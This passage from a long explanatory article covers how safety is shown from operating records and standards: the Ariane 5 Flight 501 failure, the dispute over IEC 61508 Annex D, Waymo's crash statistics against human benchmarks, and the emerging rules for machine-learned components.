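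**The demands must be independent**, meaning that the result of each does not depend on earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable for a reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after each use, but less so for software that keeps data from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

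### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 was destroyed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software that had worked without trouble on Ariane 4.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as that of the system on Ariane 4.

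Before launch, the units had to align themselves by working out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4, the alignment program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment would have taken 45 minutes or more. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board presumed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

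The program converted a variable that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The designers had checked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4.

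Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the variable became too large for 16 bits and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket tilted to more than 20 degrees from the airflow and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

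The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error so that the other could take over. According to the board, this requirement came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A shutdown makes sense when a unit has broken, but here both units were in working order and ran the same program, so the same error shut down both.

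Engineers could also have found the fault on the ground. The board thought a test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed it, but nobody ran one with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project originally planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board saw a definite risk in assuming that "previous use on Ariane 4" had validated such critical equipment.

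The reasoning was the same as in a proven-in-use claim under IEC 61508, although nobody had made a formal claim and the standard's first edition did not yet exist. Most of the conditions were satisfied. The software was essentially unchanged, and a shutdown in flight would have been hard to miss. Only the operational profile was different. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because the variable could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory. The record was also much shorter than it looked, because the alignment program ran for only 40 seconds of each flight. Even 100 flights would have given it little more than an hour of operation in the air.

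IEC's conditions would have required the engineers to analyse the difference between the two trajectories, which they did not do. The lesson is more about the danger of skipping that analysis than about the written rule, but a good operating record makes skipping it tempting. A year after the Ariane 5 failure, Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, advised the European Space Agency's suppliers on generating test cases with the same probabilities as in real use. Ariane 5's inertial units would probably have failed the first such test.

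### The dispute over Annex D

Ladkin and Littlewood favour statistical evidence, but they found Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading. They began their paper after a colleague asked how to apply the annex for a client. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and conclude that their software was good enough for SIL 2, 3 or 4.

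A typical customer might have logs of 100 million hours without a failure for an operating system and want to use it in a SIL 3 function. That is three times what SIL 3 needs on Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, which use the weak end of each level, but only a third of what it needs on Annex D's own figures. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the logs as evidence even on their own figures. An operating system keeps state while it runs, so its true input is everything it receives between start-up and shutdown, including the timing. Such a long sequence will almost never occur twice. In their view the record would be valid only if the same sequences came up again, and they do not see how anyone could show that.

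Yet Annex D calls its method "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, libraries and compilers. When an engineer quoted this sentence, Ladkin (2015) replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that it clearly showed why the annex needed revising.

Their argument about the operating system seems too strict in one respect. The testing rule requires the old and new inputs to come from the same mix, but no input has to repeat, and 3,000 simulated reactor emergencies could all be different. It is still very hard to show that the mix is the same when an operating system moves from, say, office servers to a chemical plant.

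Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the statistical model for most software, because the chance of failure may not be constant, as in their counter and leap-year examples. They also object to adding up hours from many copies. If a million copies each run for an hour, the total is a million hours, but this gives no reason to think that any copy can run for two hours. Faults also tend to cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known faults, so after finding one fault an engineer should expect more in the same component. Daniels and Tudor know of no failure model that accounts for this clustering.

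Ladkin and Littlewood had already answered part of this in 2015. A program with memory can still fit the model if engineers treat everything it receives between two resets as a single input. For example, a function that shuts down a process when the temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings. The whole series of readings determines its response, so the usual calculation applies to series instead of individual readings. This works well for protection systems, which look at a short period and then reset.

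The leap-year program does not refute the model either, because it breaks the model's conditions by having to run on a 29 February when its record doesn't include one. The million copies also break the conditions, because their record covers only short runs. But Daniels and Tudor have a good practical point, because an assessor would have to think of the leap day before noticing that the record lacked one.

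The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory, and Ladkin and Littlewood agree that most claims from operating hours are invalid. They disagree mainly about what to do next. Ladkin and Littlewood think that developers should routinely demonstrate the failure rate of safety software, although they know of very few cases where anyone has. Daniels and Tudor would put the effort into mathematical proof and better requirements. But they are less strict about their own evidence, since their main defence of DO-178, its nearly 30 years of good service, is also an argument from past operation.

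The third edition of IEC 61508 rewrites Annex D largely as its critics wanted, though the annex is still only guidance. IEC lists the revision first among the main changes to Part 7, and voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026. In the IEC draft of February 2025, the annex has a section on when operating history is a good guide to future use and another with examples of the difficulties.

The same edition also changes the rules for reuse. According to IEC, the 2016 specification let developers claim that software was proven in use only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The IEC draft of the software part incorporates that specification's requirements and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4.

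### What an update does to the record

Strictly, any change to the software sets the count back to zero. Daniels and Tudor allow one exception, when the developer can show why the change does not affect the evidence collected so far. Partitioning can sometimes provide that reason, for example when a manufacturer changes only the menu on a sensor's display.

Repairing a fault also complicates the evidence, because the failure that revealed the fault still counts. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how long the next test should be if a system fails during testing and programmers fix the fault. Their study followed an offer by the owner of a reactor to test its protection system on 5,000 simulated demands. About 4,600 demands without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the probability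 of failure per demand was below 10⁻³.

Starting again with another 4,600 demands ignores the failure, even though it seems cautious. Littlewood and Wright therefore count all the demands so far, including the failed one. They give no credit for the repair because nobody knows how much the fault had contributed to the failure rate.

| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further failure-free demands needed |
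|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

This rule is stricter than restarting the test if the failure comes early, and more lenient if it comes late. Littlewood and Wright prefer a version that aims for a high probability of completing a given period of future use without failure. Under that version, every failure makes the next test longer than the last, even if it comes at the very end. They admit that neither version accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the software much worse.

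Frequent updates can make the higher levels unreachable. If the manufacturer of the 50,000 sensors issues new firmware every month, no version will collect more than about 37 million hours, which is enough for SIL 2 but only about an eighth of what SIL 3 needs. A company that stops updating its software to protect the record will leave known security weaknesses unfixed.

A learned policy can seldom use the exception for irrelevant changes, because nobody can partition its behaviours from one another. Developers could instead run the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen inputs from real use. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

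P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the two differ).

If the outputs match on all 30,000 inputs, developers can be 95% confident that the second term is below 10⁻⁴. This takes as many inputs as a new test, but nobody has to judge whether each output is correct. The comparison could work for a policy with a few possible outputs, such as whether to brake, but would be of little use for a language model, whose wording will differ on almost every input.

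## Driverless cars: an operating record for a learned driver

Waymo's driverless taxi service is the largest public trial of using a learned system's operating record as evidence of its safety. The cars rely on learned components for tasks such as recognising other road users and predicting their movements. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

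The cars can drive without human supervision only within limits that the company sets, such as particular areas and weather conditions. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

How far would driverless cars have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do? Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the rule for failure-free testing to this question. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, they took the human rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would therefore need to drive

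−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case, since one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles and two raise it to 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

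A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list of safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is correct, but a fleet of that size would already be in public use, so its evidence would come too late for the decision to release it. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defended the original calculation by pointing out that it applies when accident-free miles are the only evidence of safety.

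### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on ordinary streets, excluding motorways. Its own crash data come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it counts crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates in two ways. It raises the injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

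| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions and rates. The intervals treat the human rates as exactly known, which makes little difference because human drivers cover far more miles than Waymo's cars. The intervals account for chance variation, but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

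The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, they had 88 instead of 169. A careful driver can avoid most intersection crashes, but can do less about being hit from behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked the comparison with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every crash that driverless-car companies reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate (95% interval 60–75%), and its rate of injury crashes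 was 81% lower (68–89%).

The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against the cars. They also did not estimate how many crashes people fail to report. The two methods agree on the direction and rough size of the difference, which is reassuring, though both depend on Waymo's published mileage.

### What the miles can and cannot settle

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained that frequent harms take fewer miles to measure, at a time when the company had only 6.1 million miles of supervised driving to analyse. The record is now long enough to establish that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same kinds of street. The same is true for serious injuries, where the difference is so large that three crashes are enough to establish it.

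Some narrower questions remain open. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than human drivers', with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's longer record now shows an 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none.

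Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, which would be enough only if nobody had died. Waymo's summary does not separate deaths from serious injuries, so up to three of its crashes could have been fatal.

A local benchmark makes the test somewhat easier. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the cities studied, not counting motorways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. Zero or one would be good evidence of a lower rate, but two would fall just short of 95% confidence. The comparison is rough because Waymo's miles are spread differently across the cities and street types.

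Because these cars cause so few serious injuries, it is reasonable to expect them to cause fewer deaths too. This inference could fail if they had a rare fault that was especially deadly.

### Choosing the human benchmark

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Because its benchmark is higher, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in the city, compared with 76% on the IIHS figures. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the choice of benchmark affects the estimated reduction more than chance does.

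A fair benchmark also depends on what people want to know. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that it is legitimate to compare a car either with that average or with how well a human could drive, but that a lower crash rate than the average does not by itself make a car safe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter principle behind the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction. Under that principle, the remaining risk should be no greater than that of a competent human driver.

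Waymo's comparison can show the effect of replacing average driving, but not that the cars meet this stricter standard. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Insurance claims allow a partial check. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which suggests that newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

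Part of the improvement in injuries could come from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures show a similar improvement, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement in injuries.

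Empty miles reduce the benefit per trip. If every mile with a passenger requires a second mile without one, an 82% reduction per mile becomes 64% per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves.

### Whether the record applies to the next car

A strict proven-in-use argument requires the software and its use to stay the same, but both change at Waymo. The company combines the miles from all its software releases and says that splitting them would weaken the statistics. This is a sensible way to measure the service's effect so far, but the total is not a test of the version now on the road.

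The fleet is large enough to replace some of this evidence quickly. Waymo's figures for March and June 2026 imply that its cars were driving about 3.9 million miles a week. To show with 95% confidence that a new release causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take less than four weeks if every car ran the release. The same test for deaths, measured against the national death rate, would take about 70 weeks. Waymo can therefore re-establish its record for injuries between updates, but probably not for deaths.

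Expansion also changes the operational profile. Waymo says it has too few motorway miles for a comparison, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Driving on slow streets provides little evidence about safety on motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. A good record in one city is more relevant to another with similar streets, but Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

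When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can request more information from a remote human agent. The crash figures are therefore valid evidence for the cars and agents together, but they do not show how safe the learned components would be alone. If Waymo gave each agent more cars to assist, or reduced the help available, it would change part of the system that produced the record.

### One fault in every car

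*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites Reuters reports of two recalls in May 2025. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor collisions with roadway barriers, and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled its software after a crash in Las Vegas.

These were systematic failures, so every car with the same software shared them. An update can also correct such a failure across the whole fleet at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

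An average crash rate can conceal a fault that all the cars share. Waymo's cars could have a dangerous weakness near schools, for example, and still have an excellent overall rate, because they spend most of their time elsewhere. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash isn't enough to show whether the cars have a general problem near schools, so investigators need to understand what caused it as well as the crash rate.

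Fleet monitoring would catch a broad deterioration sooner. Waymo's cars currently have two or three injury crashes a week. If a software release drove like an average human, they would have about 15, and Waymo would probably notice within a week. A release that failed only in a rare situation could run for much longer without noticeably changing the weekly total.

### The safety case and evidence from before release

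Waymo uses a safety case, rather than the crash comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application and context. Before releasing a version, Waymo checks the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the surrounding operations against acceptance criteria. After release, it uses crash data from public roads to check whether this process worked.

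Simulation can test software in situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, but it only covers crashes that humans had, and a learned driver may have different ones.

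Staged release limits the harm if the evidence is wrong. Waymo first drove with trained people behind the wheel. Teoh and colleagues report that it then drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, and reached 20.9 million there in 2024. Even a car with ten times the human rate of serious-injury crashes would probably have had none in 74,000 miles, so such a short stage provides almost no evidence about serious injuries.

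Conservative Bayesian inference combines this earlier evidence with miles driven. Littlewood, Bishop, Strigini and their colleagues developed it for assessors who have some confidence in a system but cannot give a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor only has to state a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than some low value ε.

The method then assumes the least favourable opinion that fits this statement. If the car is as good as the assessor hopes, its death rate is exactly ε. If it is worse than a human driver, it is only barely worse, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a good one. With h as the human rate, the assessor's confidence after t miles without a death that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

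θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−ht)).

Suppose that ε is a tenth of the human rate. To become 95% confident, an assessor would need the following mileage:

| Confidence before any driving (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good earlier evidence can therefore replace most of the driving, but weak evidence saves nothing. The approach can also help with updates. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old software met the tenth-of-human target and 95% sure that an update made it no worse, the assessor can be at least 90% sure that the new version meets the target. Then 76 million miles, or about 20 weeks of Waymo's driving, would be enough.

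The 90% is hard to justify. Engineers could base it on simulation, but a simulator may omit the same situations as the training data. The formula prevents an assessor from concluding too much from the stated confidence, but it cannot show that the confidence was reasonable.

### What critics and defenders make of it

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to measure injury rates well, because the precision of a comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller group would be expected to have. According to The Verge Today, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's total mileage is tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. This is a weak argument about the crash rates, but a better one about rare events and unfamiliar places.

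A more serious concern is that outsiders can calculate a company's crash rate only if it chooses to publish its mileage, as Waymo does. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. But this method cannot show whether any of those companies' cars crash less often than human drivers.

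After about 170 million miles of driving, Waymo estimated that its service was preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road until Waymo could prove their safety on fatal crashes would have led to more injuries. This gives defenders a strong argument for continuing a service with Waymo's record, but it does not help a new company, which has no such record and may have a worse car.

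### Why driving produces this kind of evidence

Waymo could gather this record because city driving is a bounded task. The company chooses where its cars go and can start with a small area. The harms are also easy to count, since a crash has a time, a place and usually visible damage, and the law requires the company to report it. A baseline for human drivers already existed, covering about 222 billion miles in the IIHS comparison alone.

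Most of the errors are small. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The crashes are also mostly separate, because one car hitting a barrier in Phoenix does not make another more likely to crash in Los Angeles that day. Waymo can therefore learn from many minor failures before a severe one, and even a fault shared by every car tends to cause one crash at a time.

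## How standards bodies now treat machine-learned components

Most companies cannot collect evidence the way Waymo does. A company that makes safety scanners for factory robots has to satisfy an assessor before it sells the first one, usually by showing that it followed a standard. The main standards assumed that people had written the software. Since 2024, committees for industry, cars and aircraft have published or proposed rules for components that learn from data.

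### The old advice against AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, as Braband and Schäbe (2020) report in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021).

The entry covers only the use of AI to predict or correct faults in the control system while it is running. The next entry gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself after a fault. Braband and Schäbe think both are advised against because they would make the control system unpredictable. They argue that the advice does not apply to a neural network that looks for people near a metal press, because the network is not reacting to a fault in the control system.

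Developers could still use a technique rated "not recommended". The greater obstacle was that hardly any of the other techniques in the tables produced useful evidence about a neural network.

### Why the usual evidence does not fit

Conventional software development begins with a specification. Nobody can specify what a person looks like in pixels, which is why developers use neural networks to recognize people in images. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, lists the lack of a prior specification first among verification problems.

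Without a detailed specification, developers cannot trace requirements to code. An assessor can find the lines of an ordinary program that implement "stop the press if anyone is within two metres", but in a neural network that behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, none of which is dedicated to measuring that distance.

Coverage testing also reveals very little, because it applies to the code, not the weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers would stop the network from recognising anybody, but the same test images would still achieve the same coverage.

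ISO/IEC's report therefore considers the code and the weights separately. Developers can check the code with existing methods. They can sometimes check the weights too, if an engineer chose them by hand or the model is simple enough to analyse after training. Weights are hard to check when they are too complex to understand, as they are in most neural networks.

### The classes and usage levels in TR 5469

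ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. The report gives guidance but contains no requirements. It classifies AI technology and, separately, how engineers use it.

The technology class depends on how much of the necessary evidence developers can produce:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
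- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components of several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

The usage level describes how the AI could affect a safety function. Most of the examples below are made up.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
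|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that stops a press |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A program that diagnoses worn sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
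| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A process controller that changes how often a shutdown is needed |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A program confined to its own partition |

At Level D, engineers can use AI of any class, even a model that keeps learning in operation, because partitioning or another barrier protects the safety function. At the other levels, training has to finish before the system goes into use, because a model that kept learning would drift from the behaviour engineers had tested.

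The boundary between C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that helps operators predict where leaking hydrogen will spread. The paper assigns the AI to Level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it. But if operators trust a wrong prediction and respond too late, the shutdown system may have to act more often. The independent shutdown system is still a good design and protects against wrong predictions, but ISO/IEC gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of Level C.

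The scheme is less helpful for deciding how much evidence is enough. For Class II, the entry for every usage level from A1 to C is an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to work out themselves. They choose desirable properties for the data, the training and the model's outputs, then find methods for achieving each property and criteria for accepting the results, so two competent teams could reach quite different criteria for the same network.

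TR 5469 also describes measures that engineers can build around a model. They can detect trouble and switch to another channel, use a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits, combine several diverse models, or design the system around a statistical estimate of its errors. Diverse models can make the same mistakes, a problem Knight and Leveson found in ordinary programs.

### AI in the third edition of IEC 61508

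The third edition will bring AI into the standard's scope. Voting on Part 1 (general requirements), Part 3 (software) and Part 4 (definitions) closed on 13 November 2026. The changes to Part 4 include definitions of three AI-related "software technology classes" (IEC, 2026).

The 2025 drafts were inconsistent about which classes to include. The draft of Part 1, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* from BSI, the British standards body, applies to Class I, and to Class II if developers also follow the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of Part 3, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, also mentions Class III, but the sentence is garbled and could mean that the standard either covers or excludes it. Excluding it would make more sense, since by definition nobody has adequate methods for Class III.

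In its summary of the version that went to the vote, IEC describes the change to the scope of Part 1 as a "clarification" on AI and says that the part relies on references to external guidance. Most of the detail about learned components will therefore have to come from TS 22440.

That document is a technical specification with requirements, unlike TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026. If the specification is late, developers of Class II components will have a standard that refers to requirements they cannot yet use.

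The new edition may also extend an old problem to learned components. The 2025 draft of Part 1 acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but IEC lets developers claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if they meet all the requirements. Bishop criticised a similar inference in 2005. The techniques recommended for neural networks are newer and have an even shorter record.

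### An argument for each vehicle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, takes a different approach for the car industry by asking each project to argue, with evidence, that its AI is safe enough. The committee decided that AI was changing too fast, and had too many uses in vehicles, for one detailed set of requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two existing standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a weight. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a network that has never learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The second kind of problem is usually harder to rule out in a learned component.

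The committee also wants developers to treat datasets much as they treat safety software. Developers have to analyse how a dataset could cause harm, write requirements for it, design and build it, check it, and maintain it while the vehicle is in use. An ordinary program that prepares data for the network still comes under ISO 26262, as Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*.

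Asking for an argument avoids implying that a fixed list of techniques produces a particular failure rate. But it makes assessors' work harder, because they have to judge whether each company has chosen sensible criteria.

### Learning assurance

Aviation regulators call their approach learning assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses this term for planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs well enough on data it was not trained on. EASA's 2024 guidance covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

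Industry has been working on a matching process standard, numbered ARP6983 by the American body SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Like DO-178, it concerns how developers work. Learning assurance covers the steps that produce a model's weights, while the code that runs the model still needs ordinary software assurance.

**Data.** Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, use four properties from an earlier method called AMLAS:

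- **Relevance:** the data match the conditions of use. For example, the training images come from the same model of camera as the product will have.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right. Three experts might check every image of a skin lesion.
- **Balance:** no important group of cases has too few examples.
- **Completeness:** the data cover all the intended conditions, such as both day and night for an outdoor camera.

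Balanced data can conflict with realistic testing. Suppose a network misses 1% of people by day and 5% at night. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give a miss rate of 3%. If only a tenth of the people in real use appear at night, the true rate is 1.4%. A team may want extra night images for training, but to estimate the failure rate it has to weight the results by the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use.

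**Training.** Developers record how they trained the model and how they decided to stop. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, there may be no fixed dataset to inspect, so Imrie and colleagues apply the four properties to the simulator that produces the model's experience. They also want an independent team to plan the final checks, because the developers may have adjusted the model until it passed their own tests.

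Rewards also need checking. ISO/IEC gives the example of a security camera rewarded for detecting people, which could score well by following one person while missing something important elsewhere.

A model generalises if it works on new inputs as well as on its training data. Braband and Schäbe use a very simple classifier to show how generalisation can fail. It sorts objects into a "left" or "right" group based on a single measurement, and learns from samples what each group looks like.

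Suppose the left group's measurements are normally distributed around 0 and the right group's around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the dividing line is at 5, the classifier gets about 3 objects in 10 million wrong. If the samples came from unusually steady conditions and the real standard deviation is 1.2, it gets about 150 in 10 million wrong, roughly 50 times as many. A test on 1,000 objects would almost certainly show no errors in either case.

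The estimate also depends on the measurements following a normal distribution far from the centre, where there are hardly any data. A neural network has many more inputs, and usually nobody knows the right distribution for them.

Even a model that generalises well can become unsafe if its surroundings change. ISO/IEC distinguishes two forms of this. In data drift, the inputs change, perhaps because a new sensor gives slightly different readings. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if a factory speeds up a machine, a distance that used to be safe for the operator may now be too short. Learning assurance therefore has to continue after the model goes into service.

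### Is 99% accuracy far too low?

Railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom. The paper notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, while a SIL 4 function may fail dangerously only about once in 100,000 years. On the Copenhagen Metro, some signalling functions are SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3.

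Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) limits the rate of dangerous failures. Braband and Schäbe had already suggested connecting the two by weighting each kind of error by its importance, then giving the model a share of the total failure rate allowed for the safety function.

Suppose a train meets an obstacle on the track once in 10,000 hours, and its camera system misses 1% of obstacles. The rate of missed obstacles is

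10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. For SIL 4 the rate has to be below 10⁻⁸, so the system could miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. That is a hundred times better than 99%, which is a large gap but much smaller than the comparison with 100,000 years suggests. The requirement would be somewhat stricter in practice, because the brakes and other equipment need a share of the allowed failure rate too.

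Engineers would have to count obstacles, not images, for this calculation. A camera that takes ten images a second and sees an obstacle for five seconds gives the network 50 chances to detect it. These chances are not independent, because an obstacle the network misses in one image will probably look much the same in the next. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 different obstacles, in a realistic mix, without a miss.

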